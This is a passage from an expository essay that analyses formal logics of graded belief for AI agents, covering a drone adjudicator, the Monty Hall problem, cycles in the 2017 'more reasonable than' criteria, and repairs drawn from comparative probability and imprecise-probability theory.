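2. By t₂, a faulty low-altitude drone has reported that somebody is both inside and not inside. The adjudicator treats the drone as withholding judgment.
3. By t₃, wall-penetrating radar has detected two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. The radar agent believes that destroying the building would do enough good.
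4. By t₄, the squad has repaired the low-altitude drone, which looks through a window and finds that the two men are civilians and the "weapon" is a car engine. The drone now believes that destroying the building would not do enough good.

Bringsjord and colleagues explain that, other things being equal, the adjudicator finds φ more reasonable than ψ if it believes that more agents believe φ than ψ. It can also compare believing with withholding by counting the agents that do each. But their formula requires only that, for every agent that believes ψ, there is an agent that believes φ. This can be the same agent each time, so one believer in φ is enough to match a thousand believers in ψ. To count properly, the formula would have to pair each believer in ψ with a different believer in φ.

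The paper also alternates between "more reasonable" and "at least as reasonable", which affects its four levels:

1. At least one other agent believes φ.
2. Level 1 holds, and believing φ is more reasonable than withholding judgment.
3. Level 2 holds, and believing φ is more reasonable than believing ¬φ.
4. Every agent believes φ.

Let φ be the proposition that destroying the building would not do enough good. The table below compares the published levels with those we get by counting. Ties count in favour of φ under "at least as many" but not under "more". The last column also uses "more", but puts the conditions for levels 2 and 3 in their 2017 order, so φ has to beat ¬φ first and then withholding.

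| Time | Believe φ / withhold / believe ¬φ | Published level | "At least as many" | "More" | "More", 2017 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 1 / 0 / 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| t₂ | 1 / 1 / 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| t₃ | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| t₄ | 2 / 0 / 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The published levels do not fit the published definitions on either reading. With "at least as many", φ is at level 3 throughout, as it is when the formula is taken literally. With "more", the level at t₂ should be 1 instead of 2. The 2017 order fits every row, so the conditions for levels 2 and 3 were most likely swapped in the paper's definitions but not in its example. The result at t₁ also depends on counting the agents that haven't reported yet. If the adjudicator ignored them, every agent it counted would believe φ, and the level would be 4.

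The faulty drone's report poses another difficulty because it is a contradiction, and in this system an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. The drone should therefore count as believing both φ and ¬φ, which is the opposite of withholding. Bringsjord and colleagues have the adjudicator use unspecified background information to interpret the report more sensibly.

A bigger problem is that the two agents that believe φ at t₄ have incompatible reasons. The high-altitude drone thinks the building is empty, while the repaired drone has seen people inside. The radar has detected people too, so the high-altitude drone is almost certainly mistaken, and the adjudicator has good reason to discard its report. That would leave one agent on each side, and φ would fall from its published level of 3 to level 2, or to level 1 in the 2017 order.

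Counting also treats every agent as equally reliable. Suppose two drones are each right 60% of the time and disagree with a radar that is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the radar's answer, a probability of 0.8, although counting would favour the drones' answer.

The paper's description of the adjudicator suggests something better than a head count. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem states roughly that no method of combining individual preferences into a group preference can meet a few reasonable conditions unless one member dictates the result. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that their agents supply arguments as well as preferences, and that the adjudicator can overrule one agent because another has a stronger argument. But their definition of "more reasonable" does not include the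 strength of the arguments.

The implementation, in ShadowProver, covered only part of the reasoning and used no real drones. The adjudicator took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds to reason about each of the four reports.

The 2023 paper returns to a similar scene in a simulated grid world, but no longer counts agents. The adjudicator has to decide whether there is a threat, using rules about which sensors to trust. Its belief in a threat stays at 0 when the high-altitude drone sees only the building and when a dust storm blinds the low-altitude drone. It rises to 1 when the radar detects two men around a device, and falls to −2 when the low-altitude drone sees an engine. This is a clear improvement, because failing to see anybody through a roof no longer counts as a belief that nobody is there. But whoever wrote the rules still had to decide how to rank the sensors.

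### Why "switch" beats "stay"

In the Monty Hall problem, a prize of $1 million is behind one of three doors, and there is a donkey behind each of the others. Jones chooses Door 1. The host, Monty, knows where the prize is. He opens Door 3 to reveal a donkey and asks whether Jones wants to switch to Door 2. *Argument-based inductive logics* compares two arguments. The argument for switching is correct:

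1. The prize is equally likely to be behind each door.
2. If it is behind Door 1, Monty opens Door 2 or Door 3 at random, and switching loses.
3. If it is behind Door 2, Monty has to open Door 3, and switching wins.
4. If it is behind Door 3, Monty has to open Door 2, and switching wins.
5. Switching therefore wins with probability 2/3 and staying with probability 1/3.

The argument for staying is shorter:

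1. Monty has opened Door 3, so only two doors are left.
2. The prize is now equally likely to be behind either of them.
3. There is therefore no reason to switch.

In this system, the level of a belief depends on the rule that produced it. A belief based on what somebody says gets level 1, and one based on perception gets level 4. An inferred belief gets its level by the weakest-premise rule. In the 2017 system perception gave certainty, but the newer system allows for illusions and reserves level 5 for mathematics.

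The argument for switching relies on what the agent perceives of the game, so its conclusion gets level 4. The second step of the argument for staying has no justification, except perhaps that many people assert it, so that conclusion gets at most level 1, and switching ranks higher. The group also used its program ShadowAdjudicator to look for a proof of a win for each combination of strategy and prize location. It found proofs for switching when the prize was behind Door 2 or 3, and for staying when it was behind Door 1.

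Counting believers, as in the drone example, would give the wrong answer here. Most people say Jones should stay, and many mathematicians once insisted on it, so an adjudicator that polled them would keep Door 1. Limiting hearsay to level 1, however many people repeat it, avoids this mistake.

But the same limit applies to the argument for switching. In the paper's version, Monty tells Jones that he knows what is behind each door and that one door hides the prize. Jones has only Monty's word for this, so he should believe it at level 1. The weakest-premise rule then puts the conclusion that he should switch at level 1 too, and the two arguments tie. Monty is surely a better source on the rules of his own game than the public is on probability, but the rule for testimony gives every speaker the same level.

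The levels also don't show the mistake in the argument for staying, which is that it ignores how Monty chose the door. If the prize is behind Door 1, he opens Door 3 with probability 1/2, and if it is behind Door 2, he opens Door 3 with probability 1. The prize is therefore twice as likely to be behind Door 2. If Monty had forgotten where the prize was and picked one of the other two doors at random, both probabilities would be 1/2, and staying would be as good as switching. The argument for staying would still get level 1, although its conclusion would now be true.

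The 2023 paper points out that the Monty Hall problem differs from a horse race because Monty knows where the prize is. His choice of door depends on both the prize's location and Jones's choice. Suppose instead that you bet on one of three evenly matched horses and another goes lame. Your bet didn't cause the injury, and you have no reason to switch to the third horse. Comparing the two cases can make it seem that Jones has no reason to switch either.

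In a peer review of another study of the Monty Hall problem, Bringsjord (2025) wrote that the puzzle has "precious little to do with probability" and is really a problem in formal logic. He is right that Monty's knowledge is essential, but it matters because it changes the probabilities, and an agent that calculates them can choose Door 2 by the probability criterion from 2017. Levels could still express how far the agent trusts its description of the game, which is separate from where the prize is.

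The rules also don't settle a simpler disagreement from the start of the 2023 paper. Alice sees a blue cube on a table, and Bob, looking at the same table through his glasses, says the object is an orange sphere. Alice should give her own claim level 4 and Bob's level 1, while Bob should do the reverse. Somebody who only hears them argue gives both claims level 1, and would need to know something about Bob's glasses or the lighting to decide between them.

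Reserving certainty for mathematics causes a further difficulty. According to the paper, an agent need not be certain of every theorem of elementary logic, because there are infinitely many and people have never encountered most of them. But every such theorem follows from any belief, so under the weakest-premise rule, an agent that is certain of one thing must be certain of all these theorems.

### What happened to the three criteria

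The three criteria appear to have been abandoned. 

The 2021 system replaces them with a count of agents, and the 2020, 2022 and 2023 papers do not use the relation "more reasonable than" to set levels. The 2023 paper lists probabilities as something its reasoners should be able to use, but none of its examples ranks two beliefs by probability, proof length or distance. The paper prints only some of the system's rules, and the full set is in Giancola's dissertation, so this evidence is strong but not conclusive.

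Giancola (2023), in *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents*, motivates the newer approach with a driving example. Your traffic light has just turned green, but a driver coming from the left is accelerating towards a red light. You could estimate a probability from records of similar situations, but people don't reason like that. They think it highly likely that the driver will go through the light, so they wait. Giancola argues that autonomous agents need to model this kind of reasoning to interact well with people. That seems right for predicting what people will do, but a car can model how other drivers think and still use probabilities to decide when to brake.

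The change has some advantages. A belief's source is often good evidence of how far to trust it, and the source doesn't depend on how many lines a proof takes or how the axioms are worded. The change also removes a contradiction from the 2017 system, in which a level 2 belief in φ and a level 2 belief in ¬φ each had to be more reasonable than the other. Now the agent has two arguments at the same level, although the published rules don't specify how to break the tie.

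The newer systems no longer have a general way to compare propositions that the agent cannot prove. The 2023 paper describes a robot, PERI.2, that solves a puzzle by placing coloured shapes on a grid. One clue says that the blue square belongs in one of four places. The robot finds the right one by ruling out the other three, but when fog hides some of the clues, it can't rule out all three and does not place the piece. Under the derivability criterion, it would at least have compared the distances to the remaining places, though doing nothing seems wiser in this case.

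The rules based on sources can also reverse the 2017 ranking of the claims about rain and the moon. Suppose an agent saw that last week was dry but has only heard that the moon is made of rock. It believes at level 4 that it did not rain and at level 1 that the moon is not made of cheese. "It rained last week" therefore has the value −4 and "The moon is made of cheese" has the value −1, so the claim about the moon is easier to believe.

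### Whether words are clearer than numbers

One original reason for using named grades was that lay people have difficulty with raw probabilities. They may not understand the names any better, and the papers on the later systems report no tests of the grades on users. In 2022 Giancola and colleagues said they could not call their approach cognitively adequate until experiments with people agreed with its results.

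Research on ordinary expressions of probability gives some reason for doubt. David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten found in 1985 that individuals rank such phrases fairly consistently over time, but that different people rank them differently, which matters for a system whose grades are supposed to form a ranking. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues published a study of how readers in 24 countries interpret the terms used in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, such as "very likely", which the panel defines as a probability of at least 90%. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the official ones and helped them distinguish between the terms.

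A language model that turned a reasoner's grades into ordinary prose could also change their meaning, since models and people read such expressions differently.

The best-supported remedy is to show words and numbers together, but this is difficult with the newer scales because their levels have no numerical ranges. "More likely than not" sounds like a probability above one half, yet the rule for testimony assigns this grade to anything anybody says, even if the speaker is usually wrong. These systems do record how they reached each belief, and showing people that record may be more useful. The squad would learn much more from "The radar detected two men, but the drone saw that they were working on an engine" than from "unlikely".

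## Whether the three criteria form one ordering

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord follow Chisholm in requiring relative reasonableness to be transitive. They also require it to be asymmetric, so φ and ψ can't each be more reasonable than the other. Each criterion has both properties when an agent uses it alone, because it only compares numbers. But the agent changes criterion from one pair to the next, so the resulting relation can contain cycles.

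### A cycle of three propositions

Suppose the agent planning a visitor's afternoon considers three propositions:

- φ: "The library, the museum and the café are all open." This has a probability of 0.6.
- ψ: "It is raining." This has a probability of 0.3.
- χ: "It is raining, and Jack perceives that it is raining." This has no probability, because the agent's probability function doesn't cover perception.

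The agent can't derive any of them. To make one derivable, it may add single facts about the weather, about whether a place is open, or about what Jack perceives. So ψ has a distance of 1, χ of 2 and φ of 3. (The 2017 system has no rule that whatever somebody perceives is true, so the rain and Jack's perception of it are separate facts.)

| Pair | Criterion | Comparison | More reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
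| φ and ψ | Probability | 0.6 > 0.3 | φ |
| ψ and χ | Derivability | 1 < 2 | ψ |
| χ and φ | Derivability | 2 < 3 | χ |

The first two rows make φ more reasonable than χ by transitivity. The third row makes χ more reasonable than φ. Having both violates asymmetry, so the paper's definition contradicts its own requirements.

The mistake is in the third row. χ can't be true unless ψ is, so χ's probability should be at most 0.3, half that of φ. The agent has enough information to work this out, but under the derivability criterion it ignores the probabilities it has whenever one is missing.

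Proof length and distance can't produce a cycle by themselves. An agent that used only these two would rank everything it can derive above everything it can't, then order the first group by proof length and the second by distance. Probability also ranks the propositions it covers consistently. A cycle arises when the two rankings disagree about a pair, such as φ and ψ, and a proposition without a probability falls between them in the ranking by proof length and distance. Such propositions are easy to find, since nothing about what people believe or perceive has a probability in this system.

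Transitivity can fail even if the agent is certain of its axioms and has coherent probabilities. The earlier sentences about Tuesday, the café and Jack show this when they are combined into one theory. "Today is Tuesday" has a one-line proof, the agent's belief that Jack believes the library is lending umbrellas has a three-line proof, and "The café is open" has a five-line proof. By proof length, the first is more reasonable than the second, and the second is more reasonable than the third. But the first and third both have a probability of 1, so they tie.

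### Acting on a cycle

People often explain a choice by comparing probabilities. *Comparative Probabilities* (Konek, 2019) gives the example of going to the Better Food Company instead of Sainsbury's because you think it more likely to have fresh herbs. An agent whose comparisons form a cycle can't explain its choices this way. Suppose it looks for the most reasonable of the three propositions by comparing two of them and then comparing the winner with the third. If it starts with φ and ψ, φ wins and then loses to χ. If it starts with ψ and χ, it ends with φ, and if it starts with χ and φ, it ends with ψ. The proposition left out of the first comparison always wins, so the result depends on the order in which the agent happened to list them.

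An agent that bets on its rankings can also lose money and gain nothing. Suppose it holds a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. It finds χ more reasonable than φ, so it pays a cent to exchange the ticket for one on χ. For the same reason, it pays another cent to exchange that ticket for one on ψ, and a third to get back the ticket on φ. A far-sighted agent might refuse the first trade because it foresees the other two.

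Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, describes a test in which an agent picks one proposition from each of several pairs, aiming for as many true picks as possible. The test doesn't involve a series of trades. From the three pairs in the table, our agent picks φ, ψ and χ and rejects ψ, χ and φ. It expects its picks to include more truths than its rejects, although both are the same three propositions.

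*Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability* (2022) proves a related theorem about agents that act on their comparisons of likelihood. Such an agent is systematically open to dominated choices, which do worse than some alternative whatever happens, exactly when no probability function, or set of probability functions, fits its comparisons. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) instead goes from preference to belief. It assumes that an agent's preferences are transitive and derives that its comparisons of likelihood are too.

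Even if "more reasonable" was never meant as a guide to betting, it has to guide action somehow, because the 2017 agent is supposed to explain its actions by citing what it finds more reasonable. *Consequences of comparability* (2021) takes transitivity to hold for every English phrase of the form "at least as F as", though it allows that a theorist may introduce a new expression for which transitivity fails. On this view, a relation with cycles might still be useful, but it wouldn't be what people mean by "more reasonable than".

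### The paper's other conditions

The 2017 paper imposes five further conditions on the relation and requires beliefs to be consistent. None of the first three conditions follows from the definition, although the paper states that they do.

The first two concern conjunction:

1. If ψ₁ ≻ φ₁ and ψ₂ ≻ φ₂, then ψ₁ ≻ (φ₁ and φ₂).
2. If (ψ₁ and ψ₂) ≻ φ, then ψ₁ ≻ φ and ψ₂ ≻ φ.

Both conditions hold for an agent that uses only probability or only distance, since a conjunction is never more probable than its parts and never closer to the agent's theory. Both can fail when the agent uses proof length. Suppose the axioms are "p and q" and r, and that none of these propositions has a probability. The conjunction and r have one-line proofs, while p and q need two lines each. Since r is more reasonable than both p and q, the first condition makes it more reasonable than "p and q". But r and "p and q"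 tie. "p and q" is also more reasonable than q, so the second condition makes q more reasonable than itself.

The cycle breaks the first condition with no proof longer than a line. φ is more reasonable than "It is raining", and any axiom is more reasonable than "Jack perceives that it is raining", but φ is less reasonable than the two together.

Under the third condition, a contradiction is never more reasonable than anything, and every proposition is more reasonable than a contradiction. But a contradiction is itself a proposition, so it would have to be more reasonable than itself. Exempting contradictions doesn't fully solve the problem, because a proposition the agent knows is false, such as "The moon is made of cheese", also has probability 0 and so ties with them.

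The fourth condition reverses Chisholm's two lowest grades. The fifth requires that believing a proposition always be either more or less reasonable than believing its negation. This rules out ties, so the agent must have some presumption in favour of heads or of tails before it tosses a fair coin.

The consistency requirement is even stricter. At each strength level, Γ must prove that the agent believes φ if and only if Γ does not prove that the agent believes ¬φ. The "only if" half prevents the agent from believing both. The paper uses only this half to prove that higher levels imply lower ones, though the lottery violates it. The "if" half forces the agent to believe one or the other. Even at level 5, then, the agent must be certain of heads or certain of tails before the toss. It could never withhold judgment, although two of the five levels compare believing with withholding. Deleting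 "if and" from the requirement fixes this.

The definition of "evident" also needs a correction, because the printed wording, "there is a ψ", makes level 4 the same as level 3. Restoring Chisholm's "for every" solves this only if the ranking has a top. Suppose three beliefs rank above all the others but form a cycle, each less reasonable than the next. Then no belief is certain, because every belief is less reasonable than some other. No belief is evident either, because only beliefs that are certain can be more reasonable than an evident one. None of the agent's beliefs is therefore above level 3.

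### How each criterion treats "and", "or" and "not"

Many of these failures occur because a proposition's logical structure affects each criterion differently. The table covers the case where probabilities are coherent, the theory is consistent, and proof length is measured in lines.

| | Probability | Proof cost | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (φ entails ψ) | ψ never ranks below φ, because it is true whenever φ is | ψ can rank below φ, because deriving it can take extra lines | ψ never ranks below φ, because any theory that proves φ also proves ψ |
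| Conjunction | Never ranks above a part, because it is true in no more cases | Can rank above both parts, if it is an axiom and they are not | Never ranks above a part, because proving it also proves the part |
| Disjunction | Never ranks below a part, because it is true in at least as many cases | Often ranks below a part, because adding "or" takes another line | Never ranks below a part, because proving the part also proves it |
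| Negation | The probability of φ fixes that of ¬φ, because they add up to 1 | Never compares φ with ¬φ, because the theory can't prove both | The distance of φ need not fix that of ¬φ, because the agent measures each separately |

The last row raises a problem for ranking "It rained last week" above "The moon is made of cheese". If we set aside the tie at probability 0 and the agent uses distance, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord intend, then by Chisholm's fourth axiom "The moon is not made of cheese" should be more reasonable than "It did not rain last week".

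Both propositions are derivable, so the agent compares their proofs. "It did not rain last week" is an axiom, so its proof takes one line. "The moon is not made of cheese" takes at least three, because the agent has to derive it from the facts that the moon is made of rock and that nothing made of cheese is made of rock. The agent therefore finds "It did not rain last week" more reasonable, which is the reverse of what the axiom requires.

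### When a ranking fits some probabilities

A ranking can be transitive and still be one that no assignment of probabilities could produce. Snow traces the study of such rankings to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. In 1949 de Finetti considered rankings of finitely many propositions that meet four conditions:

- Any two propositions are comparable, though they may tie.
- The ranking is transitive.
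- An uncertain proposition ranks below a tautology and above a contradiction.
- If C is incompatible with both A and B, then A ranks at least as high as B exactly when "A or C" ranks at least as high as "B or C".

The last condition, quasi-additivity, is a counterpart to addition that uses no numbers. It implies Chisholm's fourth axiom, which the example of rain and cheese violates, so the example violates quasi-additivity too.

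De Finetti conjectured that some probability function fits every ranking of this kind. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved him wrong in 1959. Imagine a race between five horses, a to e, with exactly one winner. Their counterexample, as Snow gives it, meets all four conditions and includes these comparisons:

| More credible | Less credible |
|---|---|
| a, c or d wins | b or e wins |
| a or e wins | c or d wins |
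| b or c wins | a or d wins |
| d wins | a or c wins |

In each column, a, c and d appear twice and b and e appear once, so if the horses had probabilities, the two columns would have the same total. But every proposition on the left would have to be more probable than the one beside it, which would make the left column's total larger.

Ruling out all such cases takes an infinite list of axioms, which *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) calls the finite cancellation axioms. Roughly, if every outcome appears equally often on both sides of a list of comparisons, the comparisons can't all favour the same side. The cycle of φ, ψ and χ is a simple violation, because each of the three appears once on each side. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) describes how Krister Segerberg built a logic of "at least as probable as" on these axioms in 1971. Peter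 Gärdenfors simplified it in 1975.

More recent logics also cover weaker kinds of ranking. Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2022), in *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework*, imagine that Paula and Quinn both claim a stray dog. It would be odd to be "65% confident" that the dog is Paula's, but you might still find Paula's claim more convincing. In their logic, the truth of such a statement depends only on the order of the agent's degrees of belief, whatever their sizes. They distinguish three kinds of ranking of events:

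- For a capacity, the weakest kind, an event must rank at least as high as any event that implies it, and a certain event must rank above an impossible one.
- For a belief function, the ranking must also meet a weak form of additivity. If X implies Y but ranks strictly below it, and Z is incompatible with Y, then "X or Z" must rank strictly below "Y or Z".
- For a probability function, it must meet the cancellation conditions.

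Distance gives only the first kind. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a race except that one of three horses will win. "Horse a wins" and "Horse a or b wins" both have a distance of 1, because adding "Horse a wins" to what the agent knows proves both. But a contradiction ranks strictly below "Horse b wins", and adding "or horse a wins" to each produces the original pair, so "Horse a wins" should rank strictly below "Horse a or b wins". Proof length doesn't even give a capacity, since a proposition can rank below another that implies it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention one alternative in a footnote, the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. It uses belief functions, so it would give the agent a more orderly ranking than either of the criteria they chose for propositions without probabilities.

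Some apparently non-numerical theories of belief also depend on the cancellation conditions. In *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, Mierzewski (2025) studies how an agent that follows a version of Leitgeb's stability theory should revise its yes-or-no beliefs. No ordering of possible worlds by plausibility can reproduce these revisions. Mierzewski characterises them with a variant of the cancellation conditions, which contain no numbers but impose much of the structure of probability.

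A ranking may be reasonable even if no probabilities fit it. Snow discusses possibility orders, which rank a proposition by its most plausible outcome alone. These violate quasi-additivity. But if no two outcomes are equally plausible, every comparison in a possibility order can be translated into a comparison of particular probabilities, and vice versa. Snow concludes that if one of the two orders is reasonable, so is the other. So non-additivity alone doesn't make distance irrational. The cycle is a more serious fault, since it appears only when the agent mixes distance with probability.

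### Passing ties down, or making the criteria agree

The smallest repair is to apply the three criteria in order, using proof length or derivability only when two propositions are equally probable. This fixes the example about Tuesday and the café, because "Today is Tuesday" now ranks above "The café is open". But it doesn't remove the cycle, because none of the cycle's three comparisons is a tie.

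To remove the cycle, the agent has to apply the criteria in the same order of priority to every proposition. It could rank everything that has a probability above everything that doesn't. A proposition with a probability of 0.01 would then be more reasonable than a belief about Jack that the agent can prove. Or it could rank by distance first, then break ties by proof length and any remaining ties by probability. "It is raining" would then rank above "The library, the museum and the café are all open", despite being half as probable.

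Another approach is to look for conditions under which the criteria never conflict. Suppose the agent is certain of its axioms, has coherent probabilities, measures distance by counting statements, and can add any statement. Then everything it can prove has probability 1 and distance 0, everything it can refute has probability 0 and distance at least 2, and every other proposition has distance 1. A more probable proposition therefore never has a greater distance than a less probable one.

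If the agent also passes ties down to the next criterion, no cycle can arise. It ranks proved propositions first, ordered by proof length. Undecided ones come next, ordered by probability where they have one, and refuted ones come last, ordered by distance. Rain last week still ranks above a moon of cheese. But Alice and Bob tie, as does every other undecided pair without probabilities. χ would tie with φ, even though the agent could work out that χ is at most half as probable.

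A finer measure of distance could separate Alice from Bob if the probabilities had a special form. In one of Snow's examples, five outcomes have probabilities of 16/31, 8/31, 4/31, 2/31 and 1/31. Each outcome is more probable than all the less probable ones combined. If the agent measures a proposition's distance by its most probable outcome, a more probable proposition again never has a greater distance. *Ordinal and Probabilistic Representations of Acceptance* uses such probabilities, which it calls "big-stepped", to propose a solution to the lottery paradox.

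All tickets in a fair lottery are equally likely to win, so it doesn't have such probabilities. The first way of making the criteria agree requires giving up the paper's verdict in the murder case, and the second excludes the paper's trillion-ticket lottery.

### Putting everything on one scale

A cycle is impossible if every proposition has a number on the same scale, and probability is the obvious scale. The weighted distances in the murder case partly achieve this. *Cost-based abduction and MAP explanation* proves that finding the lowest-cost proof of some facts, when assumptions and rules have suitable costs, is equivalent to finding the most probable explanation in a Bayesian network.

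The most probable explanation can involve the less probable suspect. Suppose Alice had a 0.3 chance of keeping the gun, while Bob had a 0.1 chance each of buying it, borrowing it, stealing it or getting it as a gift, and at most one of these could happen. "Alice kept it" is the most probable single explanation. But Bob's four explanations have a total probability of 0.4, so if one of the two owned the gun, Bob is the more likely murderer, with a probability of about 0.57. The agent therefore has to add up the probabilities of each suspect's explanations instead of comparing only the most probable ones. *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks* (1992) presents a framework that assigns probabilities to the hypotheses. The framework must assume that some hypotheses are independent, which a programmer would need to check in each case.

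Lazic (2026), in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, argues that plausibility and probability can share a scale in court. According to relative plausibility theory, judges and juries compare the prosecution's explanation with the defence's and decide which is more plausible, considering factors such as simplicity and coherence. Lazic appeals to Richard Cox's theorem that any numerical degrees of plausibility that meet certain consistency requirements can be converted into probabilities. The ratio of two explanations' plausibilities then becomes the odds of one against the other, given the evidence.

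On this scale, extra assumptions make an explanation less plausible. In Lazic's example, the prosecution claims that the accused committed a murder alone, and the defence claims that six unconnected people did it together. If the evidence fits both equally well, the prosecution's explanation is still F times as plausible, where F is a penalty for the defence's unlikely assumptions. This penalty resembles the preference for the shorter story about Alice's gun, but its size can reflect how improbable the assumptions are. Lazic treats choosing F like any other judgment about the strength of evidence.

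Cox's theorem can't fix the 2017 definition, because it applies only to plausibilities that are already real numbers, and real numbers never form a cycle. Somebody also has to supply F. Logical induction would in principle provide the missing numbers for mathematical statements, but an agent usually has to estimate them. The common scale removes the cycle but requires the numbers whose absence led Govindarajulu and Bringsjord to use proofs and distances.

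### Leaving some pairs unranked

An agent could instead accept that it can't compare some propositions. The simplest rule is to compare two propositions only when both have probabilities or neither does. Then φ ranks above ψ, and χ can't be compared with either, so the cycle disappears. But the agent also can't make some comparisons it was built to make. For example, if it has attendance records for the library and only a remark about the café, it can't choose between them.

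The definitions of the strength levels would also need to change, because several treat a missing comparison as favouring the belief. When the agent can't compare believing a proposition with withholding judgment, withholding is not more reasonable, so both the proposition and its negation can be acceptable. Likewise, a belief that is more reasonable than withholding but can't be compared with any other belief would count as certain, since nothing is more reasonable. To avoid this, the agent needs a second relation, "at least as reasonable as", which holds when two attitudes are tied but not when they can't be compared. Mierzewski gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a single probability function to fit such a pair of relations, answering an open question that Konek raised.

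A better rule uses the set of all probability functions that fit what the agent knows. One proposition is more reasonable than another if every function in the set gives it a higher probability. In the visitor's case, every function gives φ a probability of 0.6 and ψ a probability of 0.3, while the probability of χ ranges from 0 to 0.3. Every function therefore makes φ more probable than both ψ and χ, and ψ at least as probable as χ, so the agent doesn't need an exact number for χ. If χ were "Jack perceives that it is raining", its probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the agent could not rank χ against φ.

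This seems the best of the repairs for an agent that has some probabilities but not all of them. It removes every cycle, because the comparisons that many transitive rankings agree on are also transitive. The theorem about dominated choices implies that it also protects an agent that acts on its comparisons. But it requires functions that cover propositions about belief and perception, which the 2017 function doesn't, and a way to compute what those functions have in common. *Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) offers a looser alternative, which replaces probabilities with plausibility values that need only be partially ordered. In its model, "Jack gives rain at least this much plausibility" is an event, so other agents can have beliefs about it.

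Both parts of this approach face philosophical objections. Elliott (2025), in *How to Read a Representor*, argues that treating a set of probability functions as a record of the comparisons they share has significant limitations. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The Case for Comparability*, argue that English comparatives don't allow gaps, so if two things are each at least as F as themselves, one must be at least as F as the other. Many philosophers reject this principle, especially in ethics. But a programmer could accept it and still let the agent return no verdict, as long as users understand that no verdict means the agent doesn't know which proposition is more reasonable.
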